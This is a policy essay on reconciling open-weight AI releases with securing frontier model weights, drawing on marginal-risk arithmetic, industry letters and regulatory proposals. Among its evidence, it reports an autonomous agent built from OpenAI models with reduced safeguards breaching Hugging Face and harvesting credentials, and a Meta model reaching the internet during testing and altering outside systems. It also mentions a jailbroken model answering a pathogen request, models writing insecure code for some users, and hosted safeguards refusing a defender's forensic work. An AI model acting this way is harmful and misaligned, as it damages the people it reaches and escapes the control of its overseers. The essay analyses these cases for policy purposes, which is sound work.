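*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to compare how long withholding an AI model delays different groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal weights, distill a model or wait for a foreign company to publish a similar one. Small defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, have fewer ways to obtain a withheld model. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at its own constant rate, λ. The chance that a member of the group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), which is also the share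 of the AI model's usefulness that publication would add for the group.

Commey's starting rates for obtaining a substitute are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, an adversary would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it would therefore add more to the defenders' expected capability than to the adversaries'. The rates are illustrative, not measured, so the result shows only that the case is possible.

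Commey does not conclude that release is the better policy. An amateur criminal who had no other way to get the capability would get nearly all of it from publication.

One implication of the model supports the critics. Adversaries who are denied an AI model can get a substitute by theft, among other routes, so if a government made theft harder, withholding an AI model would delay them for longer. A government that wanted to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and was succeeding at weight security, would therefore have less reason to encourage the publication of strong models.

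So step 1 works as a rule of thumb for models that would give amateurs a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere, but not as a general principle.

### Other explanations for the same policy

Even if step 1 holds, ruling out nonproliferation as the aim does not establish that the policy pursues market share and influence. Other motives would also lead a government to oppose the theft of model weights and welcome their publication.

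The most obvious motive is the wish to stay ahead of China. The White House gave that reason in its 2025 plan. The section on protecting innovations, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with the words "Maintaining American leadership in AI". Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that spending billions of dollars on infrastructure and tightening chip controls would do little good if Beijing could steal the latest trained models. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes the theft of unreleased models as the main danger, saying it could strengthen China's military as well as its economy.

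This explanation relies on a gap between steps 1 and 2, because the weights that officials most want to guard are usually better than the ones companies publish. Officials treat chips in a similar way. In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), Krishnan defended the sale of older Nvidia chips to China by saying "We're not giving them our best." The wish to keep a lead could likewise explain why a government would hold back its best models and allow the release of weaker ones, but not why it would *encourage* anyone to publish the weaker ones. That requires a further reason, such as benefits to American startups and researchers, or influence abroad.

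A second possible explanation is that the government respects the developer's choice. Protecting a model's weights from theft is compatible with letting their owner release them, so doing both does not imply a hidden commercial motive. The White House left the decision to release a model up to the developer. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that it did so even though some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

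But the administration doesn't defer to owners when it thinks a product is sensitive. It bars Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, and it required a share of the revenue from the chips it did allow. If officials had thought open models were as sensitive as advanced chips, they probably wouldn't have left the decision to the owners, so this explanation works only if they thought open models were fairly safe.

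Officials may well have thought that the open models of 2025 weren't dangerous. In August 2025 Sacks declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He was mostly rejecting the fear that one company's model would come to dominate all the others, not the fear of what a criminal could do with a published model. Still, an official who found the general alarm overblown would see little danger in the open models of that year, and could encourage their publication while sincerely opposing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Step 1 applies only to models that officials believe to be dangerous, and the argument gives no evidence that they believed this about these models.

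If officials welcomed open models because they thought them harmless, they should become more cautious as the models improve. One post by Sacks is early but weak evidence against this explanation. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard for coding web pages, he called it "concerning" because America might lose the race, and he used it to argue for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

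### Reading one motive into a committee's text

There is also a duller explanation, that different offices wanted different things and the plan has some of each.

In Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball said he did not want the entire government commenting on everything, so he sent each agency only the sections that concerned it and asked it to approve only the recommended actions relevant to its work. He compared the result to "20 or maybe 40 interagency processes" running in parallel. Agencies received the full text only at the last minute, though the Commerce Department had already seen nearly all of it because so many sections mentioned the department. The Pentagon leads the work on theft but has no role in the section on open models, so it could have approved the section on theft without considering the other section.

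That would explain why the two sections don't refer to each other, without assuming a hidden aim. Ball said in *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast by Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, that every agency wanted a mention in every recommended action and that he had to settle their turf disputes. He saw his task as finding a path that could "cobble together all the different coalitions". He described a political right that included both libertarian technologists and people who deeply distrust the big technology companies. Both camps could support open models for reasons unrelated to market share abroad, the first because it dislikes regulation and the second because open models weaken the big companies.

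For a similar reason, official talk about China may be a poor guide to the policy's motives. Ball said on the same podcast that politicians of both parties fall back on "China, China, China" when they can't agree on anything else.

The committee explanation has limits. Ball was the main drafter for most of the process, and White House offices had the complete text for about a month before release, so somebody could have noticed that the plan left out what to do about an open model with dangerous capabilities. When asked for the plan's thesis, Ball pointed to its three main parts rather than presenting it as a random collection. He named influence and security together in the last part, which he described as building AI infrastructure around the world while countering the threat of AI in the hands of "malicious foreign adversaries".

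The problem with the inference is that a policy is evidence for a motive only if other motives would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government seeking market share would write a plan like this one 90% of the time, one seeking a lead over China 80% of the time, and one concerned only with nonproliferation 20% of the time. Reading the plan should then multiply the odds that the motive was market share rather than nonproliferation by 4.5, but the odds that it was market share rather than a lead over China by only about 1.1. Real governments also have several motives at once, and the plan's text can't show how much weight each one had.

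The argument makes it hard to believe that nonproliferation alone produced a plan that encourages publication and sets no upper limit on what companies may publish. But it doesn't show that nonproliferation played no part, and it gives little basis for distinguishing a wish for customers from a wish for a lead.

### Decisions that could tell the motives apart

Better evidence would come from decisions where the three rationales imply different choices. Releasing an American model that trails the frontier is consistent with all three, so it is a poor test. A frontier release would be much more informative because it would give China the capability that makes up the American lead.

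Exempting open models from testing before release would be harder to interpret. The administration might want to protect their developers from delay, but it might also think the test is useless. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends such an exemption, arguing that putting open and closed models through the same checkpoint would create paperwork without protecting them equally. What officials put in place of the test would matter more than the exemption.

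A dangerous capability is equally dangerous whichever country it comes from, so treating Chinese models differently suggests other concerns. Stout thinks the more plausible case against Chinese open weights is about trade, and interprets Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's July 2026 warning that "open source is not open season on American IP" as making that case. Still, some reasons for treating Chinese models differently, such as hidden backdoors and political censorship, fall outside all three rationales.

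The table shows what a government would do if it acted on one rationale alone.

| Decision | Nonproliferation rationale | Lead rationale | Market and influence rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a US model below the frontier | Accept it if tests find no serious danger, or if similar models are already public | Accept it once China has a model as good | Encourage it, especially where Chinese open models are popular |
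| Releasing a US model at the frontier | Oppose it if the model has dangerous capabilities that are not yet public | Oppose it until China catches up or an American company has something better in-house | Leave it to the company, and welcome it if a free Chinese model is winning users |
| Testing open models before release | Require it, with the power to stop a release | Test how much the model would help China | Keep it light and voluntary, mainly to reassure customers |
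| Treating Chinese open models differently from American ones | No. Judge both by what they can do | Yes. Hold back Chinese developers, but let Americans learn from the weights they publish | Yes. Steer customers at home and abroad toward American models |

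## The arguments that open release and tight security fit together

US officials and their allies say open release and tight security are compatible because they apply to different models. Companies guard their best models and publish weaker ones, which win over people who would otherwise use Chinese models. This argument holds only while the published American models add little to what an adversary can already download. Many technology companies go further and argue that open release itself improves security, because defenders need capable models that no supplier can restrict. That is true only if defenders gain more from these models than attackers do.

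### Guarding the best models and publishing weaker ones

In August 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the Black Hat security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), he called open source vital, partly because startups might otherwise lack access to advanced systems. He spoke of making American open models competitive, which doesn't require publishing the best American models.

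The argument for combining open release with tight security is roughly as follows. The theft of a frontier model would harm the United States because it would give adversaries capabilities they can't download. Publishing a weaker model does almost no harm, since the model can do little that public models can't already do, and it helps startups, researchers and partner countries. The company that made a model is well placed to decide whether to publish it, because it knows what the model can do and doesn't want to give away its best product. And people abroad will use free models whoever makes them, so they may as well use American ones.

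If all of that is true, a government can accept the three rationales for guarding weights and still encourage developers to publish weaker models. Keeping the strongest models private limits the spread of dangerous capabilities and preserves the lead over China, while the published models attract users.

Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, offered partner countries American open models that they could train further for their own languages and cultures, "without embedded political orthodoxies". Those countries could run the models themselves, and American companies could provide them without releasing their best ones.

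Some American companies already divide their models this way. OpenAI sells access to its main GPT models and publishes the weaker gpt-oss, and Google does much the same with Gemini and Gemma. Publishing one model doesn't commit a company to publishing the next, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) points out about Inkling, the first model from the American startup Thinking Machines. Its founder, Mira Murati, worked at OpenAI in 2019, when the company held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

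A company can also have a safety reason to guard weights it intends to publish. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the startup Thinking Machines, describes a staged release. A small group first gets access through the company's servers, then the public does, with monitoring, and the weights may follow if the evidence supports it. Meanwhile, defenders find and patch weaknesses the model could exploit. Anthropic took the first step with Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding software flaws, by giving a few trusted organizations early access. A thief who took the weights at that stage would have them before defenders had finished patching.

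Security concerns lend some support to the hope of displacing Chinese models. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer call Chinese labs the global default for open weights. Besides CAISI's jailbreak results, they cite tests in which Chinese models were easier to hijack than American ones, and in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. Businesses might avoid those problems by switching to American models.

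But the switch would not remove the Chinese model from the internet, and an attacker who preferred it could still use it. Displacing Chinese models therefore helps honest users and American influence, but does little for nonproliferation unless Chinese developers respond by publishing less. They might instead publish better models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes a product director at the Chinese developer Z.ai as saying that being open was necessary "for people to use our models".

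### How much an American release adds

The claim that weaker models are safe to publish rests on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what already exists. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* describes marginal risk as the central idea of a 2023 Stanford brief led by Rishi Bommasani.

Capability can be measured in months of progress at the frontier. Suppose, for illustration, that the best foreign open model trails the frontier by six months, so anyone can download a model roughly as capable as the best closed model of six months ago. If an American company then publishes a model that trails by seven months, an adversary gains almost nothing, because it could already download a slightly better one. If the American model trails by only one month, the adversary gains five months of progress that it could not download before.

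In general, a release adds no capability if the American model's lag is at least as large as the foreign model's.

| American release trails the frontier by | Best foreign open model trails by | Capability the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | None |
| 6 months | 6 months | None |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2 months of progress |
| 1 month | 6 months | 5 months of progress |
| 0 months | 6 months | 6 months of progress |

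If the foreign lag stays constant, the last column also shows how much sooner the adversary gets the capability. In the one-month lag example, foreign developers would have published an equally good model five months later anyway, so defenders lose five months of preparation.

The same arithmetic gives a reason to treat theft and publication differently. A thief who took the frontier model would gain six months of progress, or more if the company had a better model it hadn't yet released. The thief would gain nothing from the publication of the seven-month-old model, because anyone can already download something as good. It is therefore consistent to spend heavily on preventing the theft while welcoming the release, even though publication reaches far more people.

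Thinking Machines applied a similar test to Inkling and a smaller version of it, but compared capabilities directly instead of counting months. It ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and general misuse, and gave four outside organizations early access. It then trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, to see what an attacker could do with them once the safeguards were removed. These versions did no better on weapons and hacking tasks than open models that were already available. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

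The Thinking Machines test is a serious attempt to do what the officials' argument requires, and it answers one objection to testing open models at all. Burak Oktenli, the independent researcher whose Washington Examiner article defended the federal testing exemption, argued that users alter an open model so much after release that a test of the original could be obsolete within days. He would rather test the systems people run, with their tools and permissions. But an attacker won't submit a system for testing, and Thinking Machines showed that a developer can do some of the attacker's work in advance. The test can still miss what the model could do, since someone may later find a better way to train it or give it better tools.

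### Where the calculation can go wrong

It is hard to know which numbers to use in this subtraction. Uren reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models to be four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. An American release that trails by five months would add nothing if the best foreign open model trails by four, but would add two months of progress if that model trails by seven. A company could choose whichever measure suited it without saying anything false.

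A model's overall lag can also hide a smaller lag in a dangerous capability. An American open model might trail by seven months on average but by only two in virology, perhaps because its developer trained it on a lot of biology. If the best foreign open model trails by six months in virology, the American release advances openly available virology capability by four months. The calculation has to cover each dangerous capability separately. It should also consider how easily people can use the model, because a small model that runs on a laptop may give new people access to an old capability. Thinking Machines checked ease of use, among other things, for this reason.

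The capability gained in a month also depends on how fast models are improving. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every ten months, five months of progress would make those tasks about 1.4 times as long. If it doubled every four months, they would become about 2.4 times as long in the same period. A rule that allowed American companies to publish models one month ahead of the best foreign ones would therefore permit a larger lead in capability as progress sped up.

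The argument also assumes that American policy can't affect the foreign lag. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, published by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, says foreign open models will remain available whether or not the United States restricts its own developers. This is true of models people have already downloaded, but less certain of future ones. Uren cites reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. If Chinese developers published nothing for another six months, their best open model would trail the frontier by twelve months instead of six. An American release that trailed by seven months would be harmless under the original numbers, but would now put openly available models five months further ahead.

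Small steps can also add up. Suppose four companies, within a few weeks, each publish a model one month better than the best open model at the time. Each could truthfully say it added only a month, but together they would have cut open models' lag behind the frontier from six months to two. American and Chinese developers could continue this indefinitely, with each release raising the baseline for the next.

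The most important assumption is that companies will hold back their best models. Most of the leading companies do so now because they sell access to them. But a company that is slightly behind and short of customers may gain more by publishing a near-frontier model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 in July 2026, than by selling a second-best product. Nothing in the Action Plan would stop an American company in that position from doing the same. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the balance will change as its own models approach the frontier. It plans to publish a more detailed framework, including conditions for stopping a release, but it would still decide for itself whether those conditions were met.

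The goal of displacing Chinese models also conflicts with safety. In the example, the safe American release trails by seven months and the foreign model by six, so a developer who only wants the most capable free model would choose the foreign one. Brookings predicts wide adoption for American open models that are on par with or better than the best Chinese ones. A model exactly on par would satisfy both aims, but companies can't match Chinese models that precisely while those models keep improving. American models might instead win users through better support, smaller size, fewer political restrictions or more trust in the supplier. If they have to win on capability, each month of advantage over Chinese models also gives adversaries an extra month of progress.

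The officials' defense therefore describes a coherent policy that the United States could adopt. The policy would need agreed measurements for each dangerous capability, regular checks on the best foreign models, and a way to stop a company from publishing a model too far ahead of those foreign models. The Action Plan provides only part of the measurement, through CAISI's testing.

### The case that openness protects

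On July 24, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a three-page letter from 25 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more computing power and shared training data. ComplexDiscovery reports that the list of signatories roughly doubled within a day, with OpenAI and Google among the new names. A later version, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

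Much of the letter is about competition and cost. Its security argument is that relying only on closed models is risky too. People can break into them or misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If a few closed models dominate, each is a single point of failure for everyone who depends on it. With open models, many independent researchers can look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The signatories also say that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to attacks.

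The letter is compatible with guarding the weights of closed models. Its signatories distinguish ordinary distillation from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", and want targeted legal and commercial measures against them. Stout takes a similar position but puts more emphasis on security. He wants AI companies to tighten security at their laboratories and monitor their paid services more closely for abuse, while the government leaves open weights alone.

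The signatories admit that a developer loses control of published weights, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Yet they ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which conflicts with that admission because the evidence would come too late to prevent the release of the model that caused the harm. NTIA's plan to wait and monitor has the same problem. The signatories also call for rigorous testing, which could find a danger before publication, but they don't ask anyone to withhold a model that does badly in the tests.

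The argument relies heavily on a comparison with open-source software. The letter begins with programmers who shared their code in the 1980s, and it notes that such software now supports most of the internet as well as the US military. The signatories say this experience showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". When a volunteer finds a mistake in open-source code and proposes a correction, the maintainers publish an update, and users install it because the mistake put them at risk.

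Weights differ from open-source software at nearly every step of finding and fixing flaws. A reviewer can't read billions of numbers and spot the one that makes a model willing to help with a cyberattack. Studying models' behavior and internal workings has still been valuable. Thinking Machines observes that we know how easily people can remove a model's refusals only because researchers could experiment on open weights. The bigger difference is that someone running a flawed web server wants the update because the flaw endangers them, while a model's willingness to write malware endangers other people, and the person running it may have chosen that version on purpose.

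The parallel works much better for flaws that hurt the user, such as hidden backdoors or a tendency to write insecure code, than for deliberate misuse, which is the main worry behind the nonproliferation rationale. An honest business benefits when outsiders find such flaws, and it will probably install a corrected version.

Many signatories also profit from open models. Besides chipmakers and cloud companies, they include Meta and Mistral, which publish their own models, and venture capital firms that fund startups wanting to avoid paying for closed ones. These interests don't make the security argument wrong, and closed companies have interests too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed labs stand to gain from more scrutiny of open models. But the 270 signatures are weaker evidence of a broad technical consensus than the number suggests, because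 many of the organizations would have signed a letter in favor of cheaper models whether or not openness protected anyone. OpenAI's signature is a little more informative because its main business is selling closed models, though the letter did not commit it to publishing anything.

### How Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a breach

The best-known evidence for the defenders' argument is an attack on Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing system. The agent gained deeper access, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with public models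 or datasets.

To work out what had happened, the security team had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial frontier models hosted on their developers' servers. The analysis involved sending the models many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. In a later post quoted by Brookings, the company said it had first tried Claude Opus and Fable.

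The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company's systems. The team used the model to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face did not know at the time what had attacked it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack came from a combination of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for an internal test. Hugging Face therefore relied on an open model to defend itself against closed models that had escaped OpenAI's control.

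That illustrates the letter's claims that closed models can fail and that defenders sometimes need a model nobody can restrict. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats and doesn't have the same stake, reached a similar view. Its *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised other organizations to plan for the same problem with safeguards.

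Still, the incident supports a narrower conclusion than some advocates drew from it. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised having a capable model tested and ready to run in-house before an attack.

AI companies can also address the blocked requests without publishing weights, by verifying defenders in advance and giving them less restricted versions of their models. Uren mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI already ran programs giving security firms and researchers access to advanced models for finding software flaws. Such a program would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had joined before the attack. It would not by itself have kept the sensitive data in-house, and thousands of smaller organizations might never qualify.

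GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used, was probably weaker than the models that attacked the company. Forlini cites reports that it was about as good as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, while the attackers included the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and its more capable successor. The signatories' demand for comparable capabilities may therefore be too strong, at least for forensic work, where the defender reads logs after the attack. If a weaker model is enough, the incident supports publishing weaker models but gives no reason to publish frontier models.

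The incident also gives some support to the officials' wish for American open models. An American company under attack by American AI had to turn to a Chinese developer's model for help. That worked, but a company with legal or contractual reasons not to use a Chinese model would have wanted a good American one to download.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

An attacker can download the same open model that Hugging Face can. Uren, who opposes a ban on foreign open models, expects people to strip the safeguards from increasingly capable open models, and expects such models to soon be capable of the sort of hacking that OpenAI's models did. Whether publishing a model makes the world safer therefore depends on what attackers and defenders can each do with it, and how quickly.

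Stout makes the strongest practical argument that open models help defenders. He says a frontier subscription costing $200 a month can't protect billions of devices, whereas small open models could affordably check emails for phishing, review logs and sort through alerts. Much of this work doesn't need a frontier model. He also points out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published the automated bug-finding systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source. Defenders far outnumber attackers, and most of them have little money, so free tools can help them a lot.

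Defenders have to do more than find flaws, though. They must write a fix, test it and install it everywhere, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Thinking Machines therefore treats the net effect of a capable open model as uncertain. The model could help defenders find and patch weaknesses first, but it could also help attackers exploit many unpatched systems faster. A head start would help defenders, and a staged release gives them one, whereas publication alone lets everyone download the weights at the same time.

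The imbalance between attack and defense may be worse in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the industry letter in a post for the company. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case. A vaccine manufacturer with the same model as the attacker would still need time to produce vaccines in its factories.

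Frank thinks people who worry about this misunderstand the obstacles. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs practical laboratory skill, equipment and materials, and has to get past the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Text from a model supplies none of these, and closed models can provide much of the same text. Frank therefore wants Congress to strengthen biosecurity controls directly and leave open models alone. The Action Plan's proposals on DNA screening are a step toward stronger controls.

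This is a good reason to invest in screening, whatever happens to open models. It is a weaker reason to ignore the models, because better advice might reduce the skill an attacker needs, and the developer of a closed model can cut off a suspicious user. It also doesn't apply to hacking, because a hacker needs only a computer and an internet connection, while a would-be bioweapon maker has to buy physical materials from sellers who can refuse.

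The industry's defense is therefore convincing for models that help many poorly funded defenders and add little to what attackers already have. For a model that could do something new and dangerous, the letter relies on the software analogy and the hope that defenders will keep up. Determining whether they will requires testing the particular model, however open it is.

### Trading open releases for antitrust protection

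The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 proposal would tie the two policies together. Leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbor from antitrust law, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation of their models. Without it, competitors that coordinate their behavior risk being accused of acting as a cartel. Gupta, Fuller and Speer would require any company that claimed the protection to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

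The safe harbor would cover cooperation among companies, which would have to release models openly in exchange. It would not protect a company from responsibility for what people did with its published models. The Manhattan Institute argues that American open releases are currently voluntary and occasional, so developers can't plan around them and they choose Qwen or DeepSeek instead. A release schedule would let a startup build a product knowing that a better American model was coming. Because any company with servers could host the published models, competition among hosts would push prices down toward the cost of computing.

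This improves on the officials' case because it would give people a steady supply of American models to use in place of Chinese ones and have outsiders evaluate a model before a company publishes its weights. The companies would keep their newest models private and get more legal room to work together to protect them.

The bargain would also take away some of the owner's choice, which the Action Plan deliberately preserved. The leading labs do not publish even their older flagship models, partly because they fear distillation, and they might decide that antitrust protection isn't worth what they would have to give up. A company that never claimed the protection would not have to submit to the evaluation. It could publish a near-frontier model whenever it liked, so the proposal would not by itself limit the releases that matter most for nonproliferation.

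Much would depend on what counted as passing. An evaluator that compared each model only with existing open ones would face all the difficulties of the marginal-risk calculation, including the way small increases in risk add up. The schedule would also put pressure on the evaluator. If a model failed, the company would miss a date its customers had planned around, so the company and its customers would both want the evaluator to pass it.

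## How AI safety advocates answer

Most people who worry about dangerous AI think companies should guard their strongest models. They disagree about which weights anyone should publish, and so about what is wrong with a government encouraging both security and open release. Some would publish only models below a set danger threshold. Others would put all strong models through the same tests, pay for safer American open models, or keep the most dangerous weights private whatever other countries do. Still others take the pragmatic view that advocates should welcome the government's help with security without worrying about its motives. One person can hold several of these views.

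### A danger threshold for publication

*Beyond the Binary*, which Özcan and colleagues wrote for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, objects to asking whether AI should be open or closed, because "open-weight" covers very different models. In mid-2025, some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times the size of others. The think tank wants developers to publish a model only when they have credible evidence that its risks are manageable. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank gives health data to approved scientists. Other people could run the model in a sandbox without getting a copy of the weights.

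On this view, a government can consistently promote both security and open release if it draws a line between the models it wants guarded and the ones it wants published. The Action Plan draws no such line. Before the plan came out, Özcan and colleagues thought the United States might adopt a "tier-based" policy that would encourage open release up to some level of capability and protect the most advanced models as national security assets.

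That resembles their own proposal, but a threshold based on danger would presumably stay where it was if China caught up. One that protected an American advantage would rise whenever a Chinese company published a better model, so an American company could publish a model that helped people make pathogens once a similar Chinese model was free.

Deciding where to set a danger threshold is hard. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set it with help from specialists in fields like biology, and they describe two expert reports as an example of how specialists can differ. RAND and the US National Academies both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But RAND examined general-purpose language models and was alarmed at how fast they were improving, while the National Academies mostly examined specialized tools for tasks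 such as designing proteins and were less alarmed.

A company's voluntary threshold also can't keep a capability private if another company publishes it, which is a reason to apply the same rules to everyone. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might give significant help with weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous.

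### The same tests for open and closed models

MacCarthy, the Georgetown scholar who criticized the federal review program for apparently leaving out open models, uses Meta's models to argue against that exclusion. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this plan is no reason to exempt the new model from tests its predecessor would face.

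A common objection is that testing an open model is pointless, because users can strip out its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy himself supplies an example. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese open model without its guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic, and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered. (That shows the model was willing to help, not that its instructions would have worked.)

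MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning, and that a safeguard can be worth having even if someone might remove it. The first point is weak, because the owner of a closed model can at least close the account. The second is better. Commey's model distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, who will remove any safeguards, from opportunistic ones, who may not bother, and safeguards that stop only the second group still prevent some harm. Testers can also examine a model with its safeguards already removed, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. The decision to publish would then depend on what the model can do rather than how easily people could strip its safeguards.

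Testing achieves little unless somebody can stop a model that fails. MacCarthy wants the government to ban such models. One objection is that American restraint is futile while Chinese weights are free. When Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules", as Axios reported. A US law could stop an honest American company from using a dangerous Chinese model, but not a criminal in another country.

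MacCarthy answers that most people get open models from platforms like Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that these companies are all subject to American law. He compares the ban to gun control, which he thinks improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

He underestimates how easily people can copy weights to sites outside American control. But running the largest models takes powerful hardware as well as the weights. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and very few people own machines that could run it. A small criminal group would probably have to rent them, and an American cloud company could refuse. The Chinese military wouldn't have this problem. The futility objection is therefore strong for rival states but much weaker for amateurs, who matter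 most to the nonproliferation rationale.

MacCarthy and the Just Security essay both call for making safety testing a condition of entering the American market, for Chinese and American models alike. The essay notes that China already requires developers, including foreign ones, to submit their models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public. The regulator checks political content, so this sets a precedent for controlling market access but not for safety testing. The essay says that calling Chinese open models too risky while accepting American ones uses safety as "a smokescreen for protectionism".

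### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Dario Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July 2026 statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, although people often take him to oppose them. He argues that open weights are riskier in one respect, because nobody can withdraw them, but his proposals are closer to MacCarthy's than to a prohibition.

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them to gain military superiority or repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes its weights. The worst case might be a model it trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

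His secondary fear is misuse by hackers and terrorists. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent it, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse a model.

Amodei proposes three measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The first two are mainly meant to preserve the US lead over China. The tests are meant to support nonproliferation, and Amodei says China would have to take part for them to be effective. He thinks China might agree, because it also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI. In June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent tests, with fines linked to a company's worldwide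 revenue.

OpenAI also wants mandatory federal rules based on capability. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the rules should cover a handful of well-funded laboratories and leave out startups and researchers who work far from the frontier. He adds that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", because most open models compete on cost, control and speed.

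A rule based on capability would apply to an open model at the frontier, and Lehane expects open models to come closer to today's frontier. But he does not say whether a developer should be allowed to publish such a model if it does badly on the tests.

The two companies also differ on details. In July 2026, Axios reported that they had endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI's version had neither requirement, though by September Lehane included independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI supported.

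### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, since he was the White House AI czar, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* describes. He repeated the charge in a dispute in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would shut out startups and open models. He says an AI regulator would make models wait in long queues for approval, while China imposed no such constraints.

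Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies that have low revenue or spend little on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

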